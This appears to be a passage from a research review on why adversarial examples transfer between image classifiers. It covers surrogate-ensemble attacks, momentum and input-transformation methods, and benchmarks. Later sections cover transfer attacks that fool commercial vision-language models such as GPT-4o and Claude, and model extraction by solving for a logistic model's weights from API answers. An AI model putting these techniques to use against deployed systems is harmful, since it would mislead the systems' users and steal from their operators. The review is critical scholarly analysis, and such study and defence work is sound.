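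With more surrogates, an untargeted attack may need very few queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses the target's answers to adjust the weight of each surrogate in an ensemble, whereas Liu and colleagues had kept the weights equal. With 20 surrogates and an L∞ budget of 12 on the 0 to 255 scale, the attack changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91% of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. An earlier method had needed 8 in a similar test. The criterion is lenient, because any change of the top label counts, even to a near-synonym or another correct label.

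### Contract and Conquer

None of these attacks comes with a guarantee. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) set out to provide one in *Contract And Conquer*, with an attack that trains a new substitute for each image. The attacker draws a random sample of images, picks those closest to the original, has the target label them and trains a small network on these labels. The attacker then makes an adversarial example against that network and sends it to the target.

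If the example doesn't transfer, the attacker adds it to the training set with the target's label and retrains the substitute. He also shrinks the search region, so that the next example must be closer to the last one than the last one was to the one before it. With a contraction factor t of 0.99, the distance between consecutive examples shrinks by at least 1% per round.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

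- the substitute reproduces every label in its training set, and its probability for that label exceeds the next highest by more than 2m;
- its probabilities change by at most γ per unit of L∞ distance;
- the white-box attack on the substitute succeeds in every round, inside the shrinking region.

Under these assumptions, the attack fools the target within n − 1 rounds, where ε is the perturbation budget and

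t^(n−1) · ε ≤ m/γ

Suppose the target still labels the latest example correctly. Then the retrained substitute must also label it correctly, with a margin of more than 2m. Within a distance of m/γ, no probability can change by more than m, so the substitute gives the right label throughout that neighbourhood. Once the search region fits inside it, the white-box attack cannot find an input that the substitute mislabels, which contradicts the third assumption.

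The lemma therefore depends heavily on that assumption. If no change within the budget fools the target on a given image, the assumptions can't all hold and the white-box attack must eventually fail. The lemma does not show that every black-box model is breakable. Chistyakova and Pautov say that an attacker can verify the assumptions in practice, and they name weakening the third one as future work.

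The bound may also be too loose to explain the experiments. With the paper's ε of 0.125 and made-up values of m = 0.1 and γ = 8, the guarantee needs 230 rounds. The ImageNet experiments allowed 500 queries per image, and labelling the initial training set used 300 of them, leaving 200.

In those experiments, the attack used only predicted labels and fooled ResNet-50 on all 100 images, with an average of 488 queries. Its average L∞ norm was 0.153, compared with 0.180 for the best rival attack. It also had the smallest L∞ norm on ViT-B, a vision transformer, though two attacks designed for transformers had smaller L2 norms. Both of its average L∞ norms on ImageNet exceed the stated budget of 0.125. The published algorithm should never produce an example over that budget, so the experiments must have departed from the description.

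The competing attacks all query the target directly, so the comparison lacks a baseline that transfers examples from public networks. That baseline matters because the perturbations are large. For ResNet-50, the average L2 norm of 35 corresponds to a distortion of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale for images of 224 × 224 pixels. Liu and colleagues' ensembles had fooled older networks on nearly every image with a smaller distortion and without querying the target.

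## Explanations of transfer tested since 2018

An attacker who could predict which examples will transfer would need few queries, but that requires knowing why examples transfer. Earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed to the similar, nearly linear functions that models learn, and Tramèr and colleagues pointed to how close together the models' decision boundaries lie. Researchers have since tested two newer explanations, one based on the models' gradients and the other on patterns in the training data.

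### Fragile targets, smooth surrogates and aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, ask how much a perturbation made on the surrogate raises the target's loss. If the attacker moves an L2 distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the linear approximation gives

Δℓ ≈ ε · S · R

where S is the length of the target's input gradient and R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. With full access to the target, R would be 1. R is therefore the share of the white-box damage that survives the transfer.

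Their third measure, V, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of the same data. If V is high, the surrogate's loss surface has bumps that come from its particular training sample, and an attack that climbs one may have no effect on the target.

S and V both depend on a model's complexity, meaning its capacity to fit the training data. Weight decay and other forms of regularisation reduce this capacity. Demontis and colleagues trained a simple and a complex version of several kinds of model to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST. The surrogates and targets had separate training sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker made no queries. They repeated the experiment ten times.

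Simple targets resisted direct attacks better, and simple surrogates produced examples that transferred better. The p-values were below 0.01 for all five kinds of model in the significance tests. With ten repetitions, this means the simple version did better every time. The pattern also held on DREBIN, where the attacker could only add features. On MNIST, surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it.

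Also as expected, pairs of models with better-aligned gradients (higher R) had more similar adversarial perturbations, and attacks transferred between them came closer to matching direct attacks. Both correlations were statistically significant, though the paper gives the coefficients only in plots.

S is harder to interpret. Under the loss that Demontis and colleagues used, doubling all of a model's scores doubles S but does not move the decision boundary. They therefore compare S only between models of the same kind. Comparisons across kinds are misleading. For example, one logistic regression model had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. An attacker can't compute S or R without access to the target, so Demontis and colleagues advise using a strongly regularised surrogate.

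Random forests were easy to fool on MNIST because some of their trees split on very small pixel values. One tree checked whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Such thresholds may also explain why the decision tree did so badly in Papernot and colleagues' transfer study. The forests were much harder to fool on DREBIN, where the attack changed at most 30 features.

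### How a cosine of 0.02 can be enough

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different models were nearly orthogonal. By the formula above, a transferred perturbation should therefore do only 1% to 4% as much damage as a direct one of the same length. A large perturbation makes up for this, because only its component along the target's gradient, ε · R, has to reach the target's boundary.

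The median distortion from Brendel and colleagues' direct attack on ResNet-50, about 0.08 on a 0 to 255 scale, suggests how close that boundary is. The table compares this distortion with Liu and colleagues' perturbations, using a cosine of 0.02 for the transferred examples and the typical cosine of a random direction for the noise.

| Perturbation | Distortion | Component along the target's gradient | Images still classified correctly |
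|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred, small | 1.4 | 0.03 | 84% to 100% |
| Transferred, large | 23 | 0.46 | 5% to 39% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 0.06, in either direction | 67% to 86% |

The large transferred perturbation fooled most of the images and has a component well above 0.08. No other perturbation did either. At a distortion of 23, a cosine of 0.0035 would give a component of about 0.08, enough to fool a typical image.

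This is only an estimate of scale, since the distances come from different images and the gradients aren't constant. It may also explain why the ResNets, whose gradients were the best aligned, did not transfer to one another noticeably better than to other networks. The perturbation's component is 0.23 at a cosine of 0.01 and 0.92 at 0.04, and either should be enough to cross the boundary. Alignment should therefore predict transfer best when the perturbation budget is small.

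### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the gradients of separately trained models align because models trained on similar data learn the same patterns, including some that people don't notice and that a small perturbation can reverse.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has changed every input, within a fixed limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. Ordinary training favours any useful feature, robust or not. If two models rely on the same non-robust feature, a perturbation that reverses it can fool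 both.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and gave every training image a new, usually wrong, label t. They altered each image slightly until the network classified it as t, then stored it with that label. To a person, most of the resulting training set looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

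| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups of animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, t chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, t always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence that the networks learned from the perturbations. A network that had learned from what people see in those images would assign each test image to the next class and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned from the perturbations. A reply by Goh showed that a little of the accuracy can come from visible features when t is random. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% on an unbalanced test set.

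The experiment is evidence against Tanay and Griffin's 2016 proposal that adversarial examples result from overfitting, because quirks of one network's training sample would not help another network classify new images.

Networks can learn fragile features when they have little else to learn from, but this doesn't yet explain transfer, because they might still make little use of those features after ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues therefore trained five architectures on the dataset with shifted labels. The architectures that learned more from it were also fooled more often, after ordinary training, by adversarial examples from the original ResNet-50. This is what one would expect if shared features cause transfer, but it is a correlation over five points. Architectures that resemble ResNet-50 might score high on both measures because their gradients resemble its gradients.

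Nakkiran constructed perturbations designed not to transfer, and networks could not learn a good classifier from them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore accept that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, holds that the relabelling experiment "finally provides an explanation" of transfer. Liu and colleagues' results with targeted attacks are a reason for more caution. If a perturbation towards "sea lion" adds features that all networks associate with sea lions, other networks should often classify the image as a sea lion too. When the attack used a single surrogate, other networks assigned the chosen label only 1.6% of the time. The features may have been present but too weak to outweigh those of the original class, or largely specific to the surrogate.

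### Perturbations that spare a chosen model

Models that share many weaknesses don't share all of them. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for examples that fool one network but not another. With access to both, they maximised the loss of the first minus the loss of the second. Ordinary adversarial examples made on an ImageNet ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 50.28% of the time. The new ones fooled it 0.58% of the time, while their success on ResNet-50 fell only from 99.87% to 99.63%.

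For almost every image, then, some small perturbation fools only one of the two networks. Ordinary attacks often transfer anyway, so they must tend to find directions that the networks share. Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a perturbation alone whether it would fool both of two networks, only one or neither. Classifiers trained separately for each class of image were right 91% to 92% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Transferable perturbations therefore have recognisable patterns, as the feature explanation implies, though the patterns could equally reflect similarities between the networks' gradients.

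### Identical functions, different representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a network computes from how it computes it. The paper's model network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H internal values, and outputs the weighted sum w · φ(x). A second network transforms the representation with an invertible matrix and adjusts the weights to compensate, so both networks give the same output for every input.

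Any change to the input has the same effect on both networks. But suppose that the attacker adds a perturbation δ directly to the representation. The output of the first network changes by w · δ, and that of the second by w · Qδ, where Q is the matrix that relates the two representations. If Q is a random rotation, the best perturbation for the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. With H = 512, the typical effect is about 3.5% as large. (The paper describes this effect as shrinking exponentially with H, but its own formula has it shrinking with the square root. Only the probability of strong transfer shrinks exponentially.)

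To test this on real networks, they trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks on the input worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to make them. Attacks on internal layers mostly failed to transfer, with some exceptions at the first layer. The budgets were very large, with L∞ norms from 0.25 to 1.0. If these refer to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest lets an attacker replace the whole image, so the failure of the internal attacks is more informative than the success of the input attacks.

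Gupta and colleagues also studied language models and models that take both text and images. Among these models, attacks on representations did transfer when the models' representations were closely aligned.

The result shows that transfer is caused by the functions that models learn, not by their internal workings. It can't show whether gradients or features are responsible, because networks that compute the same function have the same input gradients and respond to the same features.

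### Sixty deepfake detectors

Most transfer studies compare a few networks that differ in several ways at once. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, instead trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, one for each combination of six backbones (the main network architecture), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target.

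For each detector, they altered 2,000 fake images so that the detector would classify them as real, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. One attack was a version of AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The other, based on Carlini and Wagner's, had to keep working when the image was slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or noisy. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the surrogate, the detector used to make the altered images. On other detectors, their average success rates were 7.21% and 19.52% respectively, counting only images that the target had originally recognised as fake.

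The next table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was when the surrogate and target shared a property, with the other measured properties held fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini and Wagner's attack with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

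All eight differences are statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone respond similarly to small changes, and that detectors trained on the same data learn the same fragile features. If so, AutoAttack mostly exploits the similar responses, and the other attack mostly exploits the shared features. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure gradients or features.

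The large effects of pretraining and training data under the second attack support the feature explanation, since most of those comparisons are between different backbones. The effect of the backbone is less clear. In 40 of the 90 matched comparisons for backbone, the detectors also had the same kind of pretraining, so the pairs with a common backbone probably started from the same weights. Each combination was also trained only once, so the effect of chance in training is unknown.

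A target can still be vulnerable when the average success rate of attacks on it is low. For each image, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any of the adversarial examples fooled the target. They excluded examples made with surrogates that shared the target's backbone or its complete set of training fakes. Counted this way, the average success rate rose to 64.48%. This is an upper bound, because an attacker would have to try the examples on the target to find one that works.

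### Robust models as surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarial training made networks better surrogates on ImageNet. If transfer depends on fragile features, adversarial training should make them worse surrogates, because it teaches them to ignore those features. The study used four architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each with ordinary and adversarial training. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered images at an L∞ budget of 16/255, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

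| Surrogate | Targets with adversarial training | Targets with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary training | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Each column compares surrogates on the same targets. Adversarially trained surrogates did better in both columns, by 35 percentage points against adversarially trained targets and by 6 against ordinary ones. Comparisons across a row are less reliable because the two groups of targets may not have been equally accurate on clean images.

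The budget also matters, because the adversarially trained networks had learned to resist only changes of up to 2/255, and a direct attack at 5/255 reduced the accuracy of each to below 13%. At 16/255, an attacker can alter features that count as robust at a smaller budget. Ordinary networks also use these features, which would explain why the examples transfer to both groups. It would also explain why ordinary surrogates did poorly against adversarially trained targets, which do not use many of the fragile features that those surrogates rely on.

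Awad and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They mapped which pixels influenced two versions of a network when it classified a picture of an ostrich. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. A few such maps illustrate the idea but don't prove it. Demontis and colleagues' explanation also fits the result, because adversarial training usually makes a network's loss smoother, and smoother surrogates had transferred better in their experiments.

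### Tests that would separate the explanations

The explanations based on aligned gradients and shared features partly describe the same thing at different levels. Two models that rely on the same feature tend to have gradients that point along it, so most evidence for one explanation also supports the other.

A sharper test would be to measure the cosine between the gradients for all 3,540 pairs of the 60 deepfake detectors, then check whether shared training data still improves transfer among pairs with equal cosines. If it doesn't, gradient alignment at the original image explains the benefit of shared data. Otherwise, the models must share something else that affects transfer and that their gradients at that image don't reflect.

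One could separate the effects of smoothness and features by adding a faint artificial signal to the training images of some models but not others, much as Tramèr and colleagues did with two pixels in MNIST. Perturbations that reverse the signal should fool only models trained with it, however smooth the surrogate is. If attacks from adversarially trained surrogates still transferred better between models that don't share the signal, the advantage would have to come from smoothness or more robust features.

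Targeted attacks could also help distinguish these explanations. Alignment with the gradient of the correct label's loss implies only that the target model will become less confident in that label, while shared features should also make it choose the same wrong label as the surrogate. A direct test would check whether architectures that learn more from a surrogate's relabelled images also predict the attacker's chosen label more often.

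## Stronger transfer from surrogates (2017 to 2026)

While some researchers asked why adversarial examples transfer, others tried to make them transfer more often. By 2017, several teams had found the problem they started from, which was that examples from iterative attacks often transfer worse than those from FGSM, even though they fool the surrogate far more reliably.

Dong and colleagues measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven of their networks classified correctly. They made untargeted examples on four ordinary networks, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. The table averages the success rates over the four surrogates.

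| Attack | Surrogate itself | Other ordinary networks | Networks with ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.4% | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| Iterative FGSM, 10 steps | 99.5% | 24.2% | 7.0% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum, 10 steps | 99.5% | 52.4% | 17.0% |

Ten-step iterative attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time but fooled other networks less often than one-step attacks did. The iterative examples transferred slightly better, though, in 2 of the 12 pairs of ordinary networks.

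Dong and colleagues compared the problem to overfitting. An iterative attack greedily increases the surrogate's loss and can end in a small region where only the surrogate errs, like the one Liu and colleagues had plotted for VGG-16 in 2016. Consistent with this, success on other networks fell gradually as the number of steps rose from 1 to 10.

Perturbation size may also partly explain why iterative attacks sometimes transfer worse than FGSM. FGSM moves every pixel by the full 16, unless the pixel reaches black or white first. The iterative attack takes ten steps of 1.6, so a pixel that goes up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 from where it began. Liu and colleagues found that the iterative attack transferred slightly better when the two attacks had nearly equal distortion. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports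 that some researchers hold that iterative attacks transfer worse, while others hold that they transfer well with properly guided gradients.

### Momentum

The remedy in the table's last row is momentum, which optimisers use to smooth their path. The attack keeps a running sum g of past gradients and follows the sign of that sum:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇ₓJ(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

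The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, and μ sets how much weight earlier gradients carry. Dividing by the L1 norm puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. Setting μ = 0 gives ordinary iterative FGSM. The attack worked best with μ = 1, which weights all past gradients equally.

Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel is 0.5, then −0.3, then 0.4. Without momentum, the pixel value goes up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the running sums are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, so the value goes up all three times.

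*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) summarizes the earlier pattern as stronger adversaries being "typically less transferable". Adding momentum to the iterative attack broke this pattern, keeping its success on the surrogate and more than doubling its average success on other models. Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to a steadier direction, which helps the attack leave regions peculiar to the surrogate. They acknowledge that steadier steps also produce perturbations with a larger L2 norm, which could itself improve transfer. Their experiments with an L2 budget don't rule this out, because fixed-length steps use the whole budget only if they all point the same way.

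Later attacks also use gradients from points near the current image. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) describes one that averages the gradients at several points along the previous step's gradient direction, then adds the average to the running sum.

### Random changes to the input

In 2019 Xie and others attacked the overfitting from another side. Before computing each gradient, their attack resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size. With D for this random change, the gradient in the momentum update becomes

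∇ₓJ(D(x_t), y)

This gradient does little to strengthen a perturbation that works only when every pixel is exactly aligned, because the next resizing will misalign it. The attacker adds the resulting step to the original image and sends the target an image of normal size.

Related attacks average gradients over brighter and darker copies, mix in a little of another picture, or shuffle and rotate blocks of the image. To save time, a translation-invariant version approximates the average gradient over shifted copies by computing one gradient and blurring it.

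These methods resemble the data augmentation used in training networks. Dong and colleagues had suggested this comparison, in which the attacker "trains" an image with the surrogates as training data, and transfer corresponds to performing well on new data. On this view, more surrogates should also help.

### Fusing logits, losses or probabilities

Liu and colleagues had combined their surrogates by averaging probabilities. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits instead and applied the softmax and the cross-entropy loss once, to the result:

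l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + … + w_K l_K(x)

J(x, y) = −log softmax(l(x))_y

where l_k holds surrogate k's logits and the weights w_k add up to 1. They compared this with averaging the probabilities and averaging the losses, each time attacking three ordinary networks and testing on a fourth. These are the average untargeted success rates on the network left out:

| Averaged quantity | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | With momentum |
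|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 40.1% | 57.8% | 78.8% |
| Probabilities | 37.4% | 50.8% | 75.4% |
| Losses | 36.9% | 49.8% | 72.6% |

With three surrogates, the iterative attack transfers better than FGSM even without momentum, which would be expected if the attack overfits to a single surrogate.

Averaging losses directs an untargeted attack towards the surrogates it has already fooled, which may explain why this method came last. In a targeted attack, it favours the surrogates not yet fooled. Take an untargeted attack on three surrogates with two labels, where one surrogate still gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0.01. The table lists how fast the attacker's loss rises as one surrogate's logit for the right label falls.

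| Averaged quantity | Surrogate not yet fooled | Each fooled surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.033 | 0.33 |
| Probabilities | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Logits | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An attacker who averages losses gains ten times as much from pushing a surrogate that already errs as from pushing one that doesn't. Averaging logits weights all three surrogates equally in both targeted and untargeted attacks, so it is the safer default. The arithmetic doesn't explain why averaging logits also beat averaging probabilities.

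The momentum attack also sometimes fooled networks defended by ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues had designed to resist transferred examples. With six surrogates, it fooled the three defended networks 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of the time. For each target, however, the surrogates included the other two defended networks, so the attacker already had models trained in a very similar way.

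### The NIPS 2017 competition

NIPS, a machine-learning conference, hosted a contest in 2017 with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The organisers supplied 5,000 images similar to ImageNet's and set a perturbation budget between 4 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. They scored entries by running every attack's images through every defence. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks.

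Their untargeted entry ran ten steps of a momentum attack on the averaged logits of eight networks, four of which had some form of adversarial training. They used fewer surrogates for the targeted track. Below a budget of 8, they attacked only two networks for 40 steps, with two thirds of the weight on one that had ensemble adversarial training. At larger budgets, they used five networks and 20 steps.

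Even leading teams had trouble with targeted transfer, so first place in the targeted track isn't evidence that a chosen label transfers well. An entry could also score without real transfer when a defender had built on a public network that the entry used as a surrogate.

### One protocol for a hundred attacks

By 2026 researchers had published more than a hundred transfer attacks, often tested on different networks and compared with different attacks. Wang and colleagues reran them in their 2026 benchmark on 1,000 images with a perturbation limit of 16/255. For most tests they generated the adversarial examples on a ResNet-50. Their published averages include results on that same ResNet-50, which the table below leaves out. The seven other ordinary networks are three convolutional networks and four vision transformers.

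| Untargeted attack | Seven other networks | Five defences |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| With momentum | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| With momentum and random resizing | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| With enhanced momentum | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| MEF | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 82.0% |

MEF searches for an image whose neighbours also fool the surrogate, so that a slightly different model is likely to misclassify it too. OPS combines many input transformations with random perturbations.

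The 2017 puzzle reappears on newer networks, where iterative FGSM again ranks last. Transfer has improved greatly since 2017, at least on undefended networks.

The figures for defences overstate the attacks' success because Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image, including those a network already got wrong. Even iterative FGSM scored 39.7% on the adversarially trained network, and none of the gradient-based attacks reached 50%. Most of those errors were probably not caused by the attack.

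Wang and colleagues also found that many papers had left strong competitors out of their comparisons. Variance tuning, a 2021 method that corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points, fooled the seven other networks 54.6% of the time. Two later gradient-based attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, fooled them 31.5% and 37.7% of the time, and AI-FGTM did worse than plain momentum. Some papers on input transformations had compared their attacks only with gradient-based ones, which usually transfer less. Others had tested perturbed images as floating-point numbers, although a real attacker has to save them as image files with rounded pixel values.

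The benchmark is still unfair in one way, because it gives every untargeted attack ten iterations even though some attacks compute one gradient per iteration and others compute many. Wang and colleagues ask that future papers report how many gradients each attack computes.

### Chosen labels from a single surrogate

In 2016, Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks on a single surrogate transferred only 1.6% of the time. Zhao and others argued in 2021 that such attacks fail largely because they stop too early and use the wrong loss. Their own single-surrogate attacks, which ran for several hundred steps and used a loss based on logits, were competitive with more elaborate methods.

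The slope of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the chosen label's logit is p_t − 1, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for that label. At a probability of 0.5 the slope has size 0.5, at 0.99 it is 0.01, and at 0.9999 it is 0.0001. The gradient fades as soon as the surrogate is convinced, through the same saturation that made defensively distilled networks look robust. The logit loss is simply

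J = −l_t(x)

where l_t is the chosen label's logit. Its slope is always −1, so the attack keeps strengthening the chosen label long after the surrogate has accepted it. Extra confidence matters for transfer, as Carlini and Wagner had found when they raised their margin κ.

Fading gradients are probably only part of the explanation. The momentum update rescales every gradient, so a small one still produces a full step unless the computer rounds it to zero. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions, because cross-entropy lowers the scores of labels that compete with the chosen one, while the logit loss does not depend on those scores.

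Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ResNet-50 for 300 steps. The table lists how often each network gave the chosen label.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 54.0% |
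| Learning to transform | 100% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 77.6% |

Clean feature mixup blends the image's internal features with those of unaltered pictures during the attack. Everywhere splits the image into regions and attacks them all. Learning to transform searches for the best combination of input transformations at each step. The review's text calls Everywhere the best input-transformation attack, but learning to transform did better on all seven networks. The logit loss's score may be too low, since a 300-step attack should fool its own surrogate far more often than 57.2% of the time.

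The 2016 finding therefore describes the attacks of its time and no longer holds as a general claim about single surrogates. Newer attacks also succeed with smaller perturbations, since a budget of 16 caps the distortion at 16, compared with about 23 in 2016. Extra steps alone can't explain the change, because the 2016 attack already took 100 steps.

The old result still holds against most of the defences. The four attacks in the table made networks protected by adversarial training, random smoothing or two kinds of image purification give the chosen label at most 2.9% of the time. They succeeded 33% to 87% of the time only against a defence that removes noise before classification. OPS is an odd exception, because its targeted success rates on the four stronger defences are 36% to 49%, well above its 24% on undefended networks. That result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

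### From one surrogate to sixty-four

A different team from the one behind the 2016 study, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, asked how far adding surrogates can take a targeted attack. They collected 64 public image classifiers, drew random ensembles of 1 to 64 of them, and attacked 100 images with a budget of 8/255. On the networks left out, the success rate followed

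success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the target and the chosen label. Each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. The line has to bend eventually, since no rate can exceed 100%.

The formula is a fit to data. The paper also proves that if surrogates are drawn independently from one population, the gap between the attack's loss on new models and the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. This result doesn't imply a logarithmic law, and the 2024 team say that their surrogates don't meet the proof's assumption because they were all trained on ImageNet.

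Success also rose with T against defended networks, including two that were adversarially trained. The paper presents this as breaking adversarial training, but both networks used methods based on single-step examples, a much weaker defense than training on iterative ones.

Large ensembles create a difficulty because gradients from different networks are nearly orthogonal. The average of 30 equally long gradients is only about 1/√30, or 18%, as long as each one. The 2024 team found that plain momentum stalled as the gradients cancelled, though its success rate still rose with T. They therefore used an optimiser called CWA, which favours directions on which the surrogates agree, and randomly changed the image's frequencies.

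That advice may apply only to large ensembles. In Wang and colleagues' untargeted test with four convolutional surrogates, simple averaging fooled the four vision transformers an average of 54.4% of the time, while CWA fooled them 39.7% of the time. Two methods that adjust the weight given to each surrogate scored 54.1% and 55.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that such methods outperform equal weights, but their figures hardly support this. The most successful method, at 71.0%, fine-tunes a surrogate to generate many variants of it.

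An attack using a few similar surrogates can still fail almost completely when the attacker wants a specific label. The four transformers assigned that label to less than 1% of the averaged ensemble's targeted examples, whereas learning to transform, with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, had succeeded 42% to 94% of the time. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* reports that when the attacker could also query the target, targeted success rose as the ensemble grew from 4 to 10 to 20 surrogates.

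Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper also covers models that take both images and text. The surrogates were 12 versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and the attack moved each image's internal representation towards that of a target picture. According to the abstract, success rates on OpenAI's GPT-4o were above 90%. At a budget of 16/255, this was true for three of the five target classes: cats (99%), birds (97%) and ships (91%). The rate was 89% for deer and 52% for cars. At 8/255, the average over the five classes was 47%. An attack counted as successful if the model's description mentioned the target, even if it also described the original picture correctly.

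In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three CLIP surrogates to attack commercial models. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the average success rate was 81.4% on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and 77.1% on ten. At 8/255, the average for the six models was 47.7%. The attacked model captioned both the altered image and the target picture, and the attack succeeded if a language model rated the captions' similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test is looser than requiring a particular label, since captions can pass by describing similar scenes. With one or two surrogates, the six-model average fell to between 60.0% and 74.9%, depending on which surrogates were used, while adding a fourth raised it only to 82.2%.

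## Copying commercial vision services (2016 to 2026)

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues fooled hosted digit classifiers that had been set up for research, in attacks they called practical. That year, Liu and colleagues fooled Clarifai's own tagger without training a model on its answers. Two later studies covered larger commercial services, but one only copied them and the other only attacked them, so neither tested a full substitute attack.

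### What counts as a copy

Model extraction is the copying of a model through its answers to queries. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes two goals, accuracy and fidelity. A thief who wants to stop paying for a service needs accuracy, meaning that the copy gives right answers on the task. An attacker who is preparing a further attack needs fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same answers as the target, including its mistakes. If a target and its copy are each right on 90% of images, they may agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of them.

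A substitute attack requires only that adversarial examples transfer to the target. The strictest form of copying, functionally equivalent extraction, requires matching the target's output on every input. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* describes one such copy, which agreed with its target on every test sample and every transferred adversarial example. Copies made by training fall short of this because training is partly random, even in the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which fidelity peaked at 93.4%, although the attacker had the target's training data and settings.

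### Solving for the parameters

An attacker can copy some models exactly by solving equations, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. A logistic regression model with two classes returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). The attacker can undo this formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and offset b. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries determine it.

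In a made-up example, the model has two features. The attacker sends (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and receives probabilities of 0.269, 0.731 and 0.119. The left side of the equation is then −1, 1 and −2. The first answer gives b = −1, the second gives w₁ = 1 − (−1) = 2, and the third gives w₂ = −2 − (−1) = −1. The attacker now has the target's gradient and can run a white-box attack.

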